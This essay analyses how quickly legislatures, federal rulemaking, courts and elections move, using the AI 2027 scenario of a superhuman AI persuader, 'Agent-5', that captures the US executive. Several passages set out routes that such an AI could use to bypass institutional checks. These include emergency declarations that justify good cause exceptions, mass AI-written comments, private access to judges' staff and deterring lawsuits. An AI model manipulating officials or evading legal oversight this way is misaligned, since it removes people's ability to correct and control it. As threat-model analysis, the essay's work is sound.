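The British government recalled Parliament from its Easter break on a Saturday because British Steel's Chinese owner seemed ready to let the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe run out of raw materials, and a blast furnace that goes cold is very hard to restart. Both houses passed a bill that day giving ministers the power to direct the company's operations. The government had few people to persuade, because a British government with a secure majority largely controls the timetable of the House of Commons.

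**The bank rescue.** President Bush, the Treasury and the leaders of both parties supported a $700 billion fund to buy troubled assets from banks. The House still rejected the bill on 29 September 2008, by 228 votes to 205, and share prices fell sharply that afternoon. On 1 October the Senate passed a revised version that raised the limits on deposit insurance and added tax breaks. The House approved it two days later by 263 to 171, after 58 members switched from no to yes. Those members had already heard the experts' arguments before the first vote. By the second, the market had fallen, the bill had changed and their voters were probably telling them something different.

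**The USA PATRIOT Act.** After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the administration asked Congress for wider surveillance powers. On 9 October, Senator Russ Feingold refused unanimous consent to a plan to pass the Senate's version without amendments. The Senate debated his amendments and passed its bill two days later, by 96 to 1. Members introduced the final version in the House on 23 October, and it became law three days later. One opponent could delay the bill slightly but could not stop it when nearly everyone else wanted it.

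House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a large tax and spending bill in May 2025. The bill went through a budget procedure that opponents cannot filibuster, so the ban needed only a simple majority in the Senate. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. By November, Republicans were again seeking support for similar language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but Congress passed that bill without it.

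President Trump turned to measures that need no vote in Congress. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), an executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state ones. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no such authority.

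Congress kept working on a statute as well. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft with a three-year bar on state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. But on 19 November Trahan called for a version that lets stricter state laws stand, which would largely defeat the purpose of the original bar.

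Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, but the President keeps his veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that any AI bill will have to get past an administration that favours light regulation. In Tsebelis's terms, there may be few options that both the new House and the President prefer to the current mix of state laws.

The long delay therefore comes mostly from disagreement. No waiting period kept Congress from acting, and a persuader that could bring the two parties together might end the dispute quickly. But supporters of a bar got only one vote in the Senate, even with the President and much of the House leadership on their side, so Agent-5 would need to be much more persuasive than they were.

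It might also get what it wanted without Congress. ABC News's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that more states were regulating AI despite the President's warning. But in May 2026 Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one that relies mainly on notices. No court had yet ruled on the lawsuits against the old law by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Federal pressure may not have been the reason for the change, but it shows that anyone who wants weaker state rules can try 50 legislatures as well as Congress.

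The EU's AI Act sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select staff. The main rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from its research service, records missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that companies need. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules, and lawmakers separated this proposal from a larger package so that it could pass in time.

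The European Parliament gave the AI Omnibus its final approval on 16 June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to its *AI Act* (2026). The national governments also had to adopt it in the Council of the EU. It was signed on 8 July, published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

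Procedure, rather than disagreement, took up some of the 250 days. National parliaments normally get eight weeks to examine an EU proposal before the Council can act on it, and the regulation waited 16 days between signature and publication. But EU law allows the eight weeks to be shortened in urgent cases, and the legislators chose to bring the regulation into force three days after publication instead of the usual 20. In March 2020 the same institutions took only 19 days to pass a regulation that released money for the pandemic. The EU can legislate much faster than it did for the AI Act, provided nearly everyone involved wants it to.

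### What the fast cases shared

All three fast laws followed an emergency that people could see for themselves. A persuader can draw attention to a danger or exaggerate it, and in *AI 2027* Agent-5 convinces the military that China is building terrifying weapons. That may be enough for the President and a few generals. Getting hundreds of legislators to act within days would be harder if the evidence stayed secret, since they would have to defend their votes to people who had seen nothing happen.

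A deadline alone was not enough to make legislators act quickly, since the EU's legislators had one and used nearly all the time before it. In the fast cases, delay seemed likely to cause serious harm within days, and the people who controlled the timetable wanted the bill. In both American cases the leaders of the two parties worked together, which made it much easier to shorten the usual steps. Their support did not guarantee a majority, as the failed vote of 2008 shows, but it let them bring back a new version within four days.

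The fast laws also left much of the detail for later. The bank rescue gave the Treasury money and wide discretion over how to spend it, the PATRIOT Act expanded investigators' powers, and the steel act let ministers give orders to a company. Legislators can approve such powers quickly because they do not have to settle how officials will use them. For a persuader with influence inside the executive branch, a short law of this kind could be more useful than a long one that took years to negotiate.

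## Rulemaking, comment periods and their exceptions

When Congress gives an agency broad powers, the agency usually settles the details by making rules, which bind companies and citizens much as statutes do. Under the normal procedure, called notice and comment, the agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and then publishes a final version. A rule needs approval from far fewer people than a statute does. The agency's head, or a majority of a small commission, approves it, and a White House office usually has to clear it.

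A superhuman persuader would therefore have few people to win over. If rules still take a long time, a critic of *AI 2027* has to attribute the delay to the work involved and the waiting periods.

### The steps of a major rule

A major rule is a regulation with large economic effects, usually at least $100 million a year. The table takes its steps in order.

| Step | What sets its length | Minimum or maximum? | Who can shorten it |
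|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting and analysis | Habit; statutes and orders require the analyses but not a number of days | Neither | The agency |
| First White House review | Executive order | Maximum of 90 days, with extensions | The White House office |
| Publication of the proposal | Processing time at the government's daily gazette, the Federal Register | Neither | The agency and the Federal Register's staff |
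| Comment period | Executive orders and habit, usually 30 to 60 days | A recommended minimum | The agency |
| Answers to comments | Habit; the agency must consider what people wrote and explain the rule | Neither | The agency |
| Second White House review | Executive order | Maximum of 90 days, or 45 if nothing important has changed | The White House office |
| Publication of the final rule | Processing time again | Neither | The agency and the Federal Register's staff |
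| Delay before the rule takes effect | Statute | Minimum of 60 days | The agency, if it finds good cause |

Only the last step has a minimum length that a general statute fixes, and the agency itself can waive it.

**White House review.** The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews significant rules before agencies publish them. The order that President Clinton signed in 1993, reproduced in ASPE's *Executive Order #12866*, gives OIRA 90 days. OIRA can finish early or waive a review altogether, so the order doesn't force anyone to wait. Reviews can also run longer, because the budget director can add 30 days once and the order doesn't limit extensions that the agency head requests. One worker safety rule stayed at OIRA for three years.

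A President can change these deadlines without Congress. In October 2025, OIRA cut its review to 28 days for actions that reduce regulation and to at most 14 days for repeals of rules that are unlawful on their face (E&E News, *White House sets new deadlines for Trump’s deregulatory agenda*). Earlier that year, an executive order had extended the review to previously exempt agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) (OMB, *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*, 2025). This adds a step to those agencies' rulemaking, but it also gives the President's staff a say over all their rules, which would help a persuader who already had the President's trust.

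The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs most federal rulemaking, sets no minimum comment period. The National Archives' text of the act only requires agencies to give interested people an opportunity to submit their views. The act does contain a 30-day period, but it runs from the publication of a final rule to the date the rule takes effect.

The usual 30 to 60 days come from outside the act. Under Clinton's order, most comment periods should last at least 60 days, and President Obama's 2011 order (Federal Register, 2011) is much the same. Neither creates a legal requirement. Layne (2025), in *How Long Is Long Enough*, notes that a 2019 Supreme Court opinion nevertheless referred to a 30-day minimum under the act. In 1994 an official advisory body urged Congress to add such a minimum, with an exception for good cause, but Congress has not done so. A few statutes do set minimums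 for particular subjects, such as the 60 days normally required for Medicare rules.

An agency that allowed only ten days would take a legal risk, because courts expect a "meaningful" opportunity to comment. The size of the risk depends on the judge. Layne describes two lawsuits over one SEC rule with a short comment period. The courts that examined the period used different tests and reached different results.

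The Congressional Review Act of 1996 makes major rules wait 60 days so that Congress has time to reject them. The 60 days start when the Federal Register publishes the rule or when both chambers have received it on paper, whichever is later. GAO's *Congressional Review Act* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, examined all 462 major rules that agencies issued and submitted during the Biden administration. It found that 119 of them, about a quarter, had effective dates that were too early, although the agencies had claimed no exception. Of these, 43 allowed less than 30 days. Congress received some rules only after they were supposed to take effect.

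Much of this noncompliance seems to have come from confusion about dates. Officials told GAO that they found it hard to know which day counted as the day of receipt, and the health department sometimes counted from the wrong date because its long rules can take weeks to process for publication. The requirement is also weak, because most courts have read the act as barring lawsuits over it, so an agency that gets the date wrong usually faces no penalty. Agencies claimed an exception for another 82 rules. Altogether, agencies either missed the 60-day requirement or claimed an exception for 44% of the major rules.

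The delay would also be unlikely to stop a rule the President wanted, because both chambers must pass a resolution to reject a rule, and the President can veto that resolution. Congress has overturned 42 rules this way since 1996.

### How long rules take in practice

The best-known figure for how long rulemaking takes comes from a study of 361 major rules from 2005 to 2014 by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The median rule took 401 days from its first appearance in the government's public list of planned rules to final publication. A 30-day comment period would account for about 7% of that time, and a 60-day period for about 15%.

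Most of the other 341 days go to drafting, economic analysis, White House review, answering comments and waiting for somebody's attention. Two White House reviews of 90 days each would take up 45% of the 401 days, though reviews can be much shorter. The 401 days don't include the 60-day delay, which comes after publication. With the delay, the median rule takes 461 days to come into force, and a 60-day comment period and the delay together make up 26% of that.

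GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) found much longer times in 16 case studies. The rules took about four years on average from start to finish, with a range from about one year to nearly 14. In most cases, developing the proposal took at least as long as turning it into a final rule. The SEC's four rules took just over a year on average, while the Food and Drug Administration's took seven years.

The two studies' results differ partly because they measure from different starting points. GAO counted from the agencies' estimates of when work began, which could be years before a rule appeared on the public list. It also chose mostly health, safety and environmental rules, some of which were not major. The Cato study includes many rules from the Medicare and Medicaid agency, which typically finishes in just over a year. Neither study counts abandoned proposals, so neither shows how often a rule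 fails.

Nobody seems to have measured how much of the time was spent on disagreement. The agencies had little data on how long each part of the work took or how many staff hours it needed. Officials said that a rule moves faster if it is a management priority or has a legal deadline, and that other rules sit idle while staff work on something else. Complexity did not explain most of the variation. This suggests that a persuader could save a good deal of time just by getting managers to prioritize a rule.

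In 2010, for example, Congress passed a health insurance law and a financial reform law that mattered greatly to President Obama. According to the Cato study, agencies had completed 61 major rules under the two laws by the end of 2012. Of all the rules in the study, 46% took less than a year. The study also found that agencies had issued 22 rules without proposing or even listing them first.

### The good cause exception

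The good cause exception lets an agency skip notice and comment when it finds that the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The agency makes this finding itself and briefly explains it in the rule. Good cause also lets the agency drop both the 30-day and 60-day delays. Other exceptions cover matters such as military affairs and contracts.

Agencies often use the exception to put an interim final rule into effect first and invite comments afterwards. Despite the word "interim", the rule stays in force until the agency replaces it.

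GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) counted 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies issued 128 of them, about 11%, without a prior proposal. Of these, 116 were interim final rules. The other 12 were direct final rules, which take effect on a set date unless somebody objects. For the interim rules, GAO found that:

- agencies cited good cause for 82, and most of the others relied on a different exception or on a statute that told the agency to skip the procedure;
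- agencies asked for comments afterwards on all but one;
- 64 had no later final rule, so GAO could not check whether the agency had taken those comments into account.

Agencies used the exception much more often during the pandemic. In an ordinary year, they issued ten or fewer major rules without first proposing them, but they issued 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021. Fifty-five of the expedited rules responded to COVID-19, and 30 of those set terms for emergency loans to small businesses. Congress had told the agency to issue the loan rules without the usual notice.

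GAO did not judge whether the agencies' reasons were good, so the figures show how often officials used the exception but not whether the law allowed it each time. They still count against any argument that treats the comment period as a fixed wait. An agency can have a major rule in force within days if officials recognise an emergency.

A persuader would still need an emergency or some other reason that looks convincing in writing, but one declaration can help justify many rules. In April 2020 the health department cited the public health emergency its own secretary had declared to support a good cause finding, and the small business agency cited the President's declaration in many of its loan rules. An AI that convinced a President to declare an emergency over Chinese weapons would make later good cause findings easier to write.

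Official policy has also broadened the exception. In April 2025 President Trump directed agencies to repeal unlawful rules without notice and comment where the exception allows it. In an October 2025 memo, OIRA pressed them to do so more often. According to *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, OIRA complained that agencies were not putting enough effort into these repeals.

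Skipping comment has some logic when a rule is plainly unlawful, because the agency cannot keep the rule whatever commenters say. But whether a rule is unlawful is often disputed, and comments might show that the agency has misread the statute. The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025) introduces commentaries by three specialists and notes that some experts seriously question whether the plan is legal or wise. A report for ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure, recommends that agencies avoid claiming good cause for major rules at all.

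### What happens to weak claims

Courts read the exception narrowly and often strike down a rule if they reject the agency's reason for using it. In January 2012, the Environmental Protection Agency issued an interim rule that let Navistar, a truck engine maker, keep selling engines that exceeded a pollution limit if it paid a penalty. Its competitors sued, and a federal appeals court struck down the rule that June because it found no emergency beyond Navistar's own difficulties.

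Courts can accept a good enough reason for skipping the comment period. In January 2022 the Supreme Court accepted an interim rule that required vaccination for staff at health facilities that take Medicare or Medicaid money. The government had argued that the rule needed to be in place before winter, when infections were likely to rise.

Navistar's rule was in force for more than four months, longer than the capture in *AI 2027*, which takes about three. A persuader who needed a rule only briefly might not care if a court later struck it down, as long as no court suspended it at the start.

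### The fastest lawful routes

Suppose that every official agrees on the first day and an AI does the drafting, the analysis and the answers to comments. Suppose also that this work, White House clearance and printing take ten days altogether, which is an invented figure. The fixed periods then give these totals:

| Type of rule | Comment period | Delay before effect | Total with ten days' work |
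|---|---|---|---|
| Major rule, 60-day comment period | 60 | 60 | 130 days |
| Major rule, 30-day comment period | 30 | 60 | 100 days |
| Other rule, 30-day comment period | 30 | 30 | 70 days |
| Other rule that lifts a restriction, 30-day comment period | 30 | 0 | 40 days |
| Any rule with good cause | 0 | 0 | 10 days |

A major rule that went through the normal procedure would just miss a three-month timetable. A smaller rule would fit easily, especially if it lifted a restriction, because the Administrative Procedure Act exempts such rules from its 30-day delay. An AI that wants factories, data centres or robots free of regulation will mostly ask for rules that lift restrictions, though the largest of these would count as major and would have to wait 60 days unless the agency found good cause to skip the wait.

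The 100-day route needs no waiver and is between four and five times as fast as the median of 461 days. Most of that gain depends on the AI's work and on officials who give the rule priority. The good cause route is ten times faster again, and it needs only an agency head who will sign the finding and a White House that doesn't object.

The same table applies to people who want to restrain an AI. An agency with the legal power to restrict Agent-5 could do so within days by finding good cause. Without that finding, it would need months, even if nobody in the government disagreed. Officials who trusted Agent-5 would be much less likely to see an emergency in its behaviour than in a rival's weapons programme.

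### Drafting rules with AI

The US government has already tried to use AI to draft rules faster. In December 2025 the Department of Transportation showed its staff a version of Google's Gemini that could write them. According to ProPublica, which interviewed six employees and saw meeting notes, the department's general counsel wanted to get from an idea to a complete draft, ready for OIRA, in 30 days. He said Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce the draft itself, and that rules only had to be "good enough".

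At the demonstration, the presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90% of the writing. Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule but seemed to lack the text that would go into the federal code. Several employees doubted that the tool could replace knowledge of the subject and the case law. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. By January 2026, the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

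The 30-day target covers only the first row of the earlier table. If the rule then needed two full 90-day reviews and a 60-day comment period, the process would take 270 days in total, including those 30 days, even if the department answered every comment instantly. Faster drafting helps much more if OIRA also finishes its reviews sooner.

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk first led, made a more ambitious proposal in July 2025, which was to use an AI tool to find regulations that no statute required and eliminate about 100,000 federal rules, half of the total. According to DOGE's slides, the consumer finance bureau had used the tool to write all of its deregulations and the housing department had used it on 1,083 sections of its rules (Engadget, *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*). But Thubron's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* reported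 that the tool had also misread the law.

According to a related presentation to the housing department, AI would cut rulemaking time by at least 90%. A median rule would then take at most about 40 days, less than the customary 60-day comment period alone. The claim can therefore apply only to the time staff spend working on a rule, unless DOGE also expected the department to skip or shorten the comment period.

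The presentation estimated that the AI could review 100,000 comments in 2.4 hours, compared with 36 hours for the department's staff. In FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, a former Labor Department employee said the staff estimate was far too low, because even for urgent rules the review often took weeks. If so, the AI would save more time than DOGE claimed. The documents did not show whether the housing department had written or repealed any rule on the tool's advice.

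So far these projects have produced drafts, lists and estimates, but little evidence that rules reach the public sooner. These results are a better guide to the tools of 2025 than to Agent-5. Models have improved a great deal since the Gemini demonstration, and an AI that does legal work better than any human would not omit the text of the rule.

The legal objections may last longer than the technical ones. An agency has to give its own reasons for a rule, and challengers can ask whether any official considered the comments. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports critics' fears that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) notes that former federal officials warn courts may overturn rules that agencies wrote with AI. A superhuman drafter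 could write an explanation that satisfies a judge, but officials would still have to read it before they could truthfully call the reasons their own. For a rule with a record of thousands of pages, that could take weeks.

### Mass comments and AI-written comments

AI can also write the comments. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposal from Idaho and submitted them to the federal Medicaid website. They made up more than half of all the comments on the proposal, and people Weiss tested could not tell them from human ones. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew them.

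The number of comments for or against a proposed rule does not bind a federal agency. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million that one college student had generated with software. The commission repealed the rule that December, about seven months after proposing the repeal.

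An agency has to answer the significant points that commenters raise. Thousands of copies of one letter add little work because they all raise the same points. A thousand different technical objections would add more, and a capable AI could easily produce them. An agency with an equally capable AI could sort and answer them just as easily, so they would mainly delay agencies that still did this work by hand.

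Comments can also change the decision itself. In March 2023 the Drug Enforcement Administration proposed to limit the prescribing of controlled drugs by video call, which it had allowed during the pandemic. It received more than 38,000 comments, most of them critical. In May the agency extended the pandemic arrangements instead of finishing the rule in time, and it has extended them repeatedly since. Many patients had real reasons to object, and the agency seems to have taken those reasons seriously.

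The clearest case involving AI comes from Southern California. In June 2025 the board of the region's air quality agency voted 7–5 against rules that would have moved buyers away from gas furnaces and water heaters. Opponents had sent more than 20,000 comments, many of them through CiviClick, a company that uses AI to help campaigns write messages. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that when agency staff contacted a few of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written anything. Gas companies and local officials had also lobbied hard, so nobody can say whether the comments decided the vote, but two members could have reversed it by changing sides.

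Most of that board's members are local elected officials, who are likely to read 20,000 messages as a sign of what voters want. A presidential appointee at a federal agency has less reason to worry about such messages. Agent-5 could therefore use mass comments to frighten a local board into dropping a rule, but its opponents would find it harder to stop a federal agency that way. If the agency had issued the rule under the good cause exception, their comments would arrive after the rule had taken effect.

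## Courts and the timing of review

A person or company harmed by a government decision can usually ask a federal court to strike it down, even if every official in the executive branch supports it. Judges are therefore among the few people in government whom a captured executive cannot instruct. They also work slowly, and a good argument does little to hurry them. But this slowness supports a criticism of *AI 2027* only where the government has to wait for a court before it acts.

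### How long cases take

A civil case begins when somebody files a complaint in a district court. The federal government normally has 60 days to answer, and a private defendant has 21. Each side then files written arguments, and the judge may hold a hearing or a trial. The loser can go to an appeals court, where three judges usually hear the case, and then ask the Supreme Court to take it, which it rarely does.

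| What the courts measured | Period | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Civil case in a district court, from filing to end | Year to June 2026 | 6.9 months |
| Civil case in a district court, from filing to trial | Year to June 2026 | 33.7 months |
| Appeal that judges decided on its merits, from filing to decision | Year to September 2025 | 9.9 months |

The first two figures come from U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*. The first was 22.5 months a year earlier, probably because the courts had just closed an unusually large number of old cases. The trial figure matters little here because judges usually decide challenges to government policy on the law and the written record, and only about 0.4% of the civil cases that ended in the year to September 2025 reached a trial, according to U.S. Courts' *Table C-5*.

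The time an appeal takes depends heavily on where it is. U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary* gives medians from 5.8 months in the Eighth Circuit, in the Midwest, to 15.9 months in the Second, which includes New York. The figure for the D.C. Circuit, which hears many cases against federal agencies, is 10.9 months. Nationally, U.S. Courts' *Table B-4* puts the median at 6.0 months for getting to the last main brief, 4.4 months for the wait until argument, and 3.2 months from argument to the final opinion. (These do not add up to 9.9 because many appeals never have an oral argument.)

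A case that took the median time in both courts would last about 17 months, compared with three months for the most important part of the capture in *AI 2027*.

### What a persuader can do in court

Agent-5 advises officials in private, but federal judges have a code of conduct that generally forbids them to discuss a pending case with only one side. Agent-5 could write the government's briefs, but the other side would read them and reply, perhaps with help from its own AI. With better briefs, the government would probably still win some cases it would otherwise lose.

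Agent-5 might get around the rule if judges' staff used it for research, because it would then have private access to the judges that no lawyer has. In October 2025 two federal judges acknowledged that members of their staff had used AI on draft orders that turned out to contain serious errors.

Writing briefs faster would save only some of the time an appeal takes. The standard rules for appeals allow 40 days for the first brief, 30 for the answer and 21 for the reply, or 91 in total. A superhuman lawyer bringing an appeal could file its two briefs immediately, but its opponent could still take the full 30 days. The judges can shorten these periods, and they decide when to hear the case and how long to consider it.

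If everyone agreed on the first day, as in the earlier test, there would be no lawsuit. A superhuman persuader could therefore save the most time by talking the challengers out of suing. But a policy that affects thousands of people has thousands of possible challengers, and any one of them can start a case.

AI could also slow the courts down by making lawsuits cheaper to file. District court filings rose 18.8% in the year to June 2026, to 678 for each judgeship, but there is little sign that AI was the main cause. TRAC, which compiles federal court records, found that suits against the US government rose from 12.9% of new civil cases in June 2025 (*Civil Filings for June 2025*) to 36.9% the following March (*Civil Filings for March 2026*). Many of these suits probably came from people in immigration detention. By the end of 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin had catalogued several hundred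 cases in which somebody relied on material that an AI had made up, typically court decisions that did not exist. These cases show that litigants use AI, but not that people sue more often because of it.

### Prior approval and later review

Some government decisions need prior approval. Police officers normally need a judge's warrant before they search a home. Until 2013, several states with a history of racial discrimination had to get approval from the Justice Department or a federal court before they changed their voting rules. Most government decisions are subject only to later review, so a court can't undo them until the government has begun to act.

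Suppose a captured executive wants to exempt robot factories from safety rules, the exemption is unlawful, and a court takes ten months to decide. If the executive needs the court's approval first, the factories never get the exemption. If the court reviews the exemption only after it takes effect, the factories operate under it for ten months. The same delay obstructs the executive when review comes first and the challengers when it comes later.

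Officials in the United States rarely need a court's permission to make policy. They can issue an order or rule, or sign a contract, and defend it in court afterwards, as the Environmental Protection Agency did with its rule for Navistar's engines.

### The emergency tariffs of 2025

In 2025 President Trump imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a President regulate imports after declaring an emergency. No President had used it for tariffs before. The table starts from 2 April 2025, the date of the larger set of tariffs.

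| Date | Event | Days since 2 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2025 | The President announces tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, citing illegal drugs | – |
| 2 April 2025 | He announces tariffs of at least 10% on almost all trading partners, citing the trade deficit | 0 |
| 14 April 2025 | A wine importer and other small businesses sue in the Court of International Trade | 12 |
| 28 May 2025 | The trade court rules against both sets of tariffs | 56 |
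| 29 May 2025 | An appeals court pauses the ruling | 57 |
| 29 August 2025 | The appeals court agrees that the tariffs are unlawful but leaves them in force | 149 |
| 5 November 2025 | The Supreme Court hears the case | 217 |
| 20 February 2026 | The Supreme Court rules 6–3 that the law does not authorise tariffs | 324 |

The trade court ruled only 44 days after the businesses sued. The tariffs then remained in force for another 268 days because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), the lower courts stayed their decisions, putting them on hold during the appeals. Most of the delay came after a court had found the tariffs unlawful. A government can therefore keep a policy going without a quick win in court if it persuades a few judges to leave the policy in place in the meantime.

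Before the Supreme Court ruled, importers paid well over $100 billion under the tariffs. During that time, the President changed the rates several times, used the same law against Brazil and India, and reached trade deals with the European Union and Japan. The Court did not address refunds. Justice Kavanaugh pointed out in dissent that the government might have to repay importers who had already passed the cost on to their customers.

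On the day he lost, the President announced replacement tariffs under another law, which allows tariffs of up to 15% for up to 150 days when the country has serious balance-of-payments problems. Government lawyers had told the appeals court that this law had no obvious application to trade deficits. The challengers needed a new case to test whether the law applied, and the median civil case takes longer than 150 days.

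### Orders that act within days

Judges can move much faster when waiting would do serious harm. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, in some emergencies before hearing the other side. An order issued without hearing the other side normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. A preliminary injunction follows a fuller argument and can last until the case ends. To get either, the challenger generally has to show that it will probably win and that a later victory could not repair the harm.

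On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed an order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States, including those whose parents were there illegally. A judge in Seattle blocked it three days later. The judge's order and several later injunctions applied nationwide, protecting even people who had not sued.

In *Trump v. CASA*, decided on 27 June 2025, the Supreme Court held by 6–3 that universal injunctions probably exceed the power Congress has given federal courts. A judge may give the people who sued complete relief but may not go further just to protect everyone else. The Court didn't decide whether the citizenship order was lawful. It also left other routes open, including class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. On 10 July a judge in New Hampshire blocked the citizenship order nationwide again, this time through a class action.

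Challengers can therefore still stop a national policy quickly, but they may first have to convince a judge that thousands of people belong in one class. The ruling matters less when the government targets one company, because an order that protects that company is usually enough.

### Anthropic's two cases

A dispute of that kind began in February 2026 between the AI company Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. The department's contract barred it from using Anthropic's Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, and Anthropic refused to drop these limits. The next day, 27 February, the President told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered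 his department to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing business with it. On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)).

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the department had relied on two different laws.

In California, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. She delayed it for a week so the government could appeal. By early April the government's central purchasing agency had restored Anthropic's status, according to AI Law Wiki's *Anthropic PBC v U.S. Department of War*. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern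 District of California, 2026) described the government's record justifying its actions as "slim". The government's appeal against the March injunction was still open in October.

The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the military obtains AI during a conflict. The judges did agree to expedite the case, with all the main briefs due within 35 days, and heard argument on 19 May. They ruled 2–1 for the government on 25 September, 129 days after argument.

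The second case took 200 days, well under the D.C. Circuit's median, but the 180-day period for removing Claude had ended on 2 September. The ruling let the Pentagon continue the removal, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to. Even if Anthropic eventually wins, the department will have had many months to replace Claude.

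The lawyers finished most of their work in the Washington case by late May. The judges' deliberation took nearly two-thirds of the 200 days, and a faster or more persuasive brief-writer could not have done it for them.

### Who has to wait

Slow courts mainly hinder the people who challenge a captured executive. The executive can act first, and even if it later loses in court, it may already have what it wanted. In *AI 2027* that would include trained models, signed contracts and half-built factories, which are harder to undo than a tariff.

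Temporary orders are the main exception. An injunction issued after 17 days would arrive well within the scenario's three months. But a challenger first has to find a decision it can sue over, and there is no obvious legal way to sue a President for taking an AI's advice. Judges may also hesitate, as the D.C. Circuit did in April, to intervene in military matters. If Agent-5 had convinced the armed forces that China was building terrifying weapons, the government's lawyers could argue against intervention much more forcefully. A court also depends on the executive to obey its orders, though open defiance would attract attention that Agent-5 would probably want to avoid.

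The prospect of losing in court later can also slow a government down, because a company may hesitate to spend billions on a factory if a court might cancel the exemption that makes the factory legal. Agent-5 could reassure the investors, but they would have good reason to ask who pays if Agent-5 is wrong.

If officials turned against Agent-5 while they still controlled the executive branch, having courts review their actions afterwards would work in their favour. They could order it out of government systems in a day, as the President did with Claude, and OpenBrain would have to ask a judge to block the order. OpenBrain might get an injunction as quickly as Anthropic did in California. To keep Agent-5 out, officials would then need an appeals court to pause the injunction, and until one did, Agent-5 could be back in use.

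## Elections, fixed terms and the persuasion of voters

Voters can replace officials whom a court has no reason to restrain, but in the United States they can do so only on set dates. No single official may waive these dates, so they are harder to change than a comment period or a court schedule. Fixed dates also leave officials in office until their terms end, including any whom a superhuman persuader has already won over.

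### Who can move an election

| Date or term | Where the rule comes from | What changing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The President's four-year term, ending at noon on 20 January | Constitution | An amendment |
| Two-year House terms and six-year Senate terms, ending at noon on 3 January | Constitution | An amendment |
| Federal election day, the Tuesday after the first Monday in November | Statute | An act of Congress |
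| Primary elections, in which parties choose candidates | Mostly state law | A state law, or sometimes a governor's emergency order |

The President cannot postpone a federal election, even in an emergency. In July 2020 President Trump suggested delaying that year's election, and the leaders of his own party in Congress rejected the idea the same day. Congress could move the November date by ordinary statute, but that would not keep anyone in office longer. If Congress postponed the 2028 elections past January, the President's term would still end on 20 January 2029. House members' terms would already have ended, so there would be no Speaker. About two-thirds of senators would still be in office, so the presidency would pass to the Senate's president pro tempore, usually a long-serving member of the majority party.

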